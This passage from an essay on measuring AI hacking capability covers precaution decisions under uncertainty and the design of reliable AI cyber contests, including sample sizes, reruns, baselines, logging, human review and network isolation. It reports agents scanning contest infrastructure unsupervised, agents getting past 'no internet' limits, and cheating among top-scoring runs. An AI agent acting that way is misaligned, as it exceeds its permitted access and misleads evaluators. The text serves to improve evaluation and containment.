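| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is a fair reason to doubt the first condition, that Astra can break into "many" hardened systems, but the difficulty labels don't seem very reliable. Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Astra's failures on the elite tasks also don't negate what it did on Zero Energy.

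### The costs of a false alarm and of false reassurance

An assessor can wrongly conclude that a harmless model is dangerous or that a dangerous one is harmless. These mistakes rarely cause equal losses. As an invented example, suppose that precautions always work but cause a loss of 10 units, and that releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 200.

| | Model is dangerous | Model is harmless |
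|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | 10 | 10 (false alarm) |
| Take no precautions | 200 (false reassurance) | 0 |

Without precautions, the expected loss is 200 times the probability that the model is dangerous, so precautions are worth taking if that probability is above 5%.

In the earlier example, capable systems win a contest half the time and incapable ones win 5% of the time. Suppose the capable systems are the dangerous models. If the assessor initially thinks there is a 4% chance that a model is dangerous, the developer takes no precautions. A single win raises the estimate to 29%, which is enough for the developer to start taking them. If the assessor starts at 30%, the developer already has precautions in place and keeps them after a loss, because the estimate only falls to 18%.

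Four losses in a row would lower the estimate from 30% to about 3%, but only if they were independent, and the same bad scaffold could easily cause all four. Even AISI, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly on Zero Energy, notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

In principle, a model's failure on a test could justify lifting precautions. If 95% of dangerous models would pass the test, one failure would cut the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 2%. Failure in an ordinary contest would lower the estimate far less.

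OpenAI applied a similar asymmetry. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of early results, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It began pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements more than three weeks before concluding that the model had reached that level.

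The case against automatic precautions is that they can be expensive. If they cost 100 units instead of 10, they would be worth taking only above a 50% probability, and the win that raised the estimate to 29% would not justify them. Part of the burden falls on defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate security work at first, and attackers could still exploit any flaws that defenders missed as a result. False reassurance can do more harm when a model's weights are released, because a company can add safeguards later to a model it runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

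### How quickly a result goes out of date

In April 2025 Claude solved nothing at the DEF CON qualifier. That result accurately showed how one version of Claude performed with a particular scaffold over a weekend. A year later, Anthropic was giving a new model only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Anyone who had used the 2025 result in early 2026 as evidence that Claude posed little danger would have been relying on a test of a much weaker model.

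A failed test result can go out of date, most obviously because a new model is released. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and rated it one level below Critical. By August 7, OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating for its next model. Better scaffolds can overturn a failure just as fast, as the five weeks of work on InterCode-CTF showed. An assessor should repeat a failed test whenever a new model or a clearly better scaffold appears, however recent the last test was.

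Tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI expected the Zero Energy range to remain difficult for much longer, but models solved it the first time it was used. Once every leading model can solve a range, it no longer helps show which model is more dangerous.

Successes remain good evidence for longer than failures do, because a later failure can't undo an earlier break-in. Over time, though, others become able to do the same. AISI found in 2025 that models with downloadable weights were six to ten months behind the leading ones, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. It cautions that the lag may not hold for the larger jumps in capability since then. If the lag did hold, attackers could have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the autumn of 2027, and no company would be able to switch it off.

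## Designing a contest whose results can be trusted

DARPA's guide to the AI Cyber Challenge final lists six objectives, including creating new security companies, attracting people to the field and getting open-source projects to use AI tools. None of the six is to measure how good the systems are, which helps explain why the final left many questions open. An organiser who wants evidence as well as progress could answer most of those questions for a small fraction of the prize money.

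### State the claim first

One carefully checked success is enough to show that a machine can break into a given kind of network without help, so for that claim the organiser should spend the money on realism and checking. To show that system A finds more memory errors in C programs than system B, the organiser needs many tasks, equal budgets and a score that leaves out patches.

The organiser should publish the claim to be tested, the main measure and the planned analysis before the contest. This stops everyone, including the organiser, from picking the most flattering number afterwards. It also means that a striking result nobody planned for is only a hypothesis until it is tested in the next contest.

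### Draw tasks from a described population

Fresh tasks prevent entrants from relying on memorised answers, but organisers should also be able to identify the wider group from which the tasks are sampled. The AI Cyber Challenge's organisers listed projects that matter to infrastructure and health care, then wrote most of the flaws by hand. Choosing those projects served the public interest, but the 86% discovery rate doesn't estimate the rate for any wider group of flaws.

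An organiser could instead define the population as, say, all C and Java projects in OSS-Fuzz, draw projects at random within each language and size group, and plant each type of flaw in the proportion found in public records. Some projects will be dull. A few will fail to build, and the organiser can replace those with the next ones drawn and report the substitutions.

The tasks also need a wide range of difficulty. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, report results from picoCTF, which their institute runs. From 2021 to 2025, the teams ranked sixth to fiftieth solved between 71% and 92% of the hard tasks each year. In 2026, teams in those ranks solved all of them, and the top 50 teams finished with identical scores. To avoid this, an organiser should include tasks that the best available agent fails when tested shortly before the event, and accept that nobody may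 solve some of them.

### How many tasks

Suppose an organiser expects one system to solve 60% of tasks and another to solve 75%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each system gets its own random set of tasks, the number per system is

n = 2.80² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 149

The 2.80 combines the significance level with the 80% chance of detection, the term in brackets measures the chance variation in the two scores, and 0.15 is the difference the contest should detect. The organiser therefore needs about 150 tasks for each system, or 300 in all.

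Giving both systems the same tasks usually reduces this a great deal, because tasks that both solve or both fail no longer add noise to the comparison. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a shared set can detect with the same 80% chance:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two systems' results on each task. It depends on how often exactly one of them succeeds.

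| How the systems' successes overlap | Only the better system succeeds | Only the weaker system succeeds | Shared tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 30% | 15% | about 150 |
| Considerably | 20% | 5% | about 80 |
| The better system solves everything the weaker one does | 15% | 0% | about 45 |

The formula is approximate, and an exact test would require a few more tasks in the last row. If the systems have opposite strengths, for instance if one is good at C and the other at Java, the contest could require more than 150 shared tasks.

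Considerable overlap is more likely, because some tasks are hard for almost any system. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time and solved ten every time, so the task mattered much more than luck. The paper tested only one agent, but similar systems will probably find many of the same tasks hard.

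With the overlap in the middle row, only gaps of about 17 percentage points or more could be reliably detected using the AI Cyber Challenge's 63 flaws. Even that figure assumes the flaws were independent, and the five in shadowsocks were nearly identical. An organiser gets more information from many projects with one or two flaws each than from a few projects with a dozen each.

### Repeated runs and rehearsals

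Chance differences between runs accounted for about a third of the variance in a single result from the coding agent. Running 50 tasks twice would therefore give a standard error 29% larger than running 100 tasks once. If new tasks cost the same as reruns, they are the better use of money. But they usually cost much more, and only reruns can show whether a system is reliable.

A few reruns may not be enough to rank close rivals. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power typically takes about nine complete runs of each agent. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Comparisons based on three runs per pairing put the weaker one ahead between 28% and 44% of the time, and telling two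 pairings apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. An organiser who can't run that many should publish the margin of error and be willing to declare a tie.

A second scored run of the AI Cyber Challenge final, with the challenges in a different order, would have helped to show how much the ranking depended on when the huge Wireshark challenge arrived. It would have cost about $359,000 in computing, roughly 4% of the top three teams' prize money.

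The organisers rehearsed before the final, testing their own infrastructure from January to March 2025 and then holding unscored rounds in April, May and June. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) lists the limits for the first round as two challenges, 48 hours, $20,000 of computing and $10,000 of AI use. Zhang and colleagues report that the rehearsals exposed problems that would otherwise have caused failures in the final.

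Even so, at least six of the seven systems had a serious fault in the final. A rehearsal with two challenges can't show how systems behave under a full load, so at least one rehearsal should be as demanding as the final. Its tasks should come from projects that won't appear in the final, so that teams can't tune their systems to them.

Rehearsals should also use the judges' exact checking program. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second attempt. The judges ran each input 100 times by default, but some entrants' systems ran the input only once and so discarded a correct proof.

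DARPA required teams to keep every version that ran in a round. An organiser with such an archive could run the April versions on the final's tasks to measure how much the systems had improved between April and the final.

### Baselines and budgets

The organiser should enter a program that does nothing, a plain version of existing tools and, if possible, the previous winner. Comparing other entrants with these helps to show whether higher scores come from better systems or easier tasks. Adding the inactive program takes almost no effort, and doing so in rehearsals would have exposed the oddity in the 2016 scoring.

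Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisers build baseline systems to compete alongside the teams. Their own laboratory tests after the contest used 8,906 processor-hours of fuzzing and a few hundred dollars in model fees, though a complete competition system would cost more.

Reusing an old entrant is cheaper, and AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* includes all seven finalists' systems, the challenges and the scoring software. But according to Diecks, many of the systems depended on the contest's infrastructure, so OSS-CRS was needed to run them elsewhere.

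In Find Evil!, a 2026 contest for agents that investigate hacked computers, the security training organisation SANS supplied an open-source baseline that every entrant had to extend. If judges also score the unmodified baseline, they can see what each entrant added. But entries built on the same baseline will tend to be similar.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a track with limited resources, for developers who have one computer and little money, and another for open models, which only one finalist had fine-tuned and used. Each extra track needs its own prizes and leaves fewer teams in each track. Organisers could more cheaply publish each system's score at several levels of spending during the main run. Those scores would understate what a system designed for a small budget could do, since a team with $85,000 of computing has little reason to build one.

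### Logs, and who keeps them

DARPA required records of each system's use of language models so that it could enforce the budget, but only encouraged teams to send other unstructured logs. Teams left information out of their logs to keep their systems fast, and the records did not have to arrive in order. As a result, Zhang and colleagues usually could not tell why a system had failed on a particular flaw. They recommend recording intermediate results, decisions and the state of the machine. Even complete logs may not show which of several techniques caused a success, so the organiser should also rerun systems with parts switched off.

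Logs are also evidence that a success was genuine. Xi and colleagues distributed the correct flags with the tasks for verification, so a correct flag alone proved little. In one rejected submission, a script correctly did the mathematics of breaking two encryption keys, but then printed a flag that someone had written into its code. In another, a person had told a supposedly autonomous agent which weaknesses to exploit. The organisers found eight invalid submissions in 2024 and 2025.

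The organisers offered a bonus of up to 25% for custom or autonomous systems with detailed records, even if the systems had solved nothing. This gives teams a reason to document their failures, which most contest organisers never see. But entrants submitted the records themselves and could have edited them. It would be safer for the organiser to route all model traffic and commands through its own recording server, though this would slow the systems somewhat and make entrants less willing to reveal their methods.

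### Human review of successes

Testing patches on every team's crashing inputs, as the AI Cyber Challenge did, catches many incomplete repairs with little extra work. It also makes a team's score depend on the inputs its rivals find, so the organiser should publish a second score, based only on the organiser's own inputs, for comparison between years.

Automatic tests still miss many wrong patches. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that between 20% and 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Reviewers can estimate the error rate from a random sample. If 15 patches in a random sample of 50 are wrong, the error rate among all the patches is probably between 19% and 44%. At the pace of the earlier review by Zhang and colleagues, reviewing that sample would take about one person-week.

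Judges should also examine every leading result, because cheating may be concentrated there. In the flight-delay experiment, only ten of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, but these included the seven that scored highest. A random sample of 31 runs would have missed all ten about a third of the time.

SANS went further and had judges rerun every finalist on evidence the teams had never seen. SANS's account of this is promotional, but the procedure is sound. It was also labour-intensive, with 90 professionals producing 1,775 evaluations over the whole contest.

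### Publish the costs, the failures and the missing entrants

In a podcast after the final, Carney put the computing cost at "tens to hundreds of dollars" for each vulnerability found or patch produced. Dividing the teams' total spending by the number of distinct planted flaws they found gives about $6,600 per flaw. The organiser should publish total spending, the number of distinct results and the number of duplicates, so that readers can calculate the cost per distinct result.

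The organiser should report how many teams entered and how many remained at each stage. In the main 2025 track run by Xi and colleagues, 75 teams registered, 38 took part and 22 had at least one valid solution. The published averages cover only those 22. Counting the other 16 participating teams as zeros would lower the overall average by 42%, although some of them may have done no more than post a message in the chat. Neither average is wrong, but readers need all three team counts to interpret either one. The organiser should also name those who declined an invitation, or at least say how many of each kind declined if those invitees want to stay anonymous.

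### A show, an incentive and a measurement

Staging a contest for an audience can conflict with measuring the entrants well, because the audience wants a winner on a fixed date and a good measurement may take months of checking and end in a tie. DARPA announced the winner on stage at DEF CON about five weeks after the final ended, and later had to correct the number of planted flaws. A large first prize also requires a single winner, even if the top two entrants are indistinguishable.

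The organiser can reduce the conflict by separating the contest from the measurement. The live round decides most of the prizes. The organiser then runs the frozen systems several times on a larger set of hidden tasks and publishes those results. Holding back part of the prize money for this second stage gives teams a reason to build systems that do well in both. The organiser has to pay for computing twice, however, and AI developers may withdraw some of the models the systems use before the second stage. The press will also have quoted the first result by then, so the organiser should call it provisional from the start.

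### Safety duties

At picoCTF in 2026, some participants' agents scanned the contest's systems for open ports and submitted wrong flags faster than any person could. Kearns and colleagues think several participants could not fully supervise or predict what their agents did. A rule against attacking the infrastructure won't reliably stop such an agent. Neither will telling it that it has no internet access, as the break-ins at real companies that year showed.

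The organiser should block every outgoing connection except those to listed services, using equipment that entrants don't control. Staff should test the block before the contest by trying to get past it, and someone with authority to stop a run should watch the traffic. Isolation also improves the measurement because it prevents agents from looking up solutions. Agents lose access to manuals and software they would have in practice, but the organiser can supply local copies.

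A contest that uses real software will probably reveal real flaws, and the organiser needs people ready to handle them. After the AI Cyber Challenge, the security firm Ada Logics reproduced each suspected flaw before reporting it, to avoid adding to the poor reports that already burden maintainers. Woeste suggests that the systems themselves should check what a project counts as a security problem.

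Waiting for maintainers to fix such flaws delays the release of evidence. DARPA released four of the systems immediately but planned to hold back the challenges, data and telemetry until October so that the flaws could first be disclosed to maintainers.

Whether to publish the winning tools is a harder question. Zhang and colleagues faced a milder version of it with their own study, because details of how the systems work could help someone build malicious tools. They argue that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, which helps defenders act before attackers do. This argument is much weaker for a tool that turns crashes into working break-ins, because defenders mostly need the repair, and attackers can use the tool against everyone who is slow to install the repair.

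For such a tool, the organiser could publish the parts that find and repair flaws, and give the attacking part only to independent reviewers, who would rerun it and report the results. As with elicitation bounties, this secrecy would make the result harder to check and might keep little from attackers. The organiser must settle this policy before entries open, because it affects who will enter.
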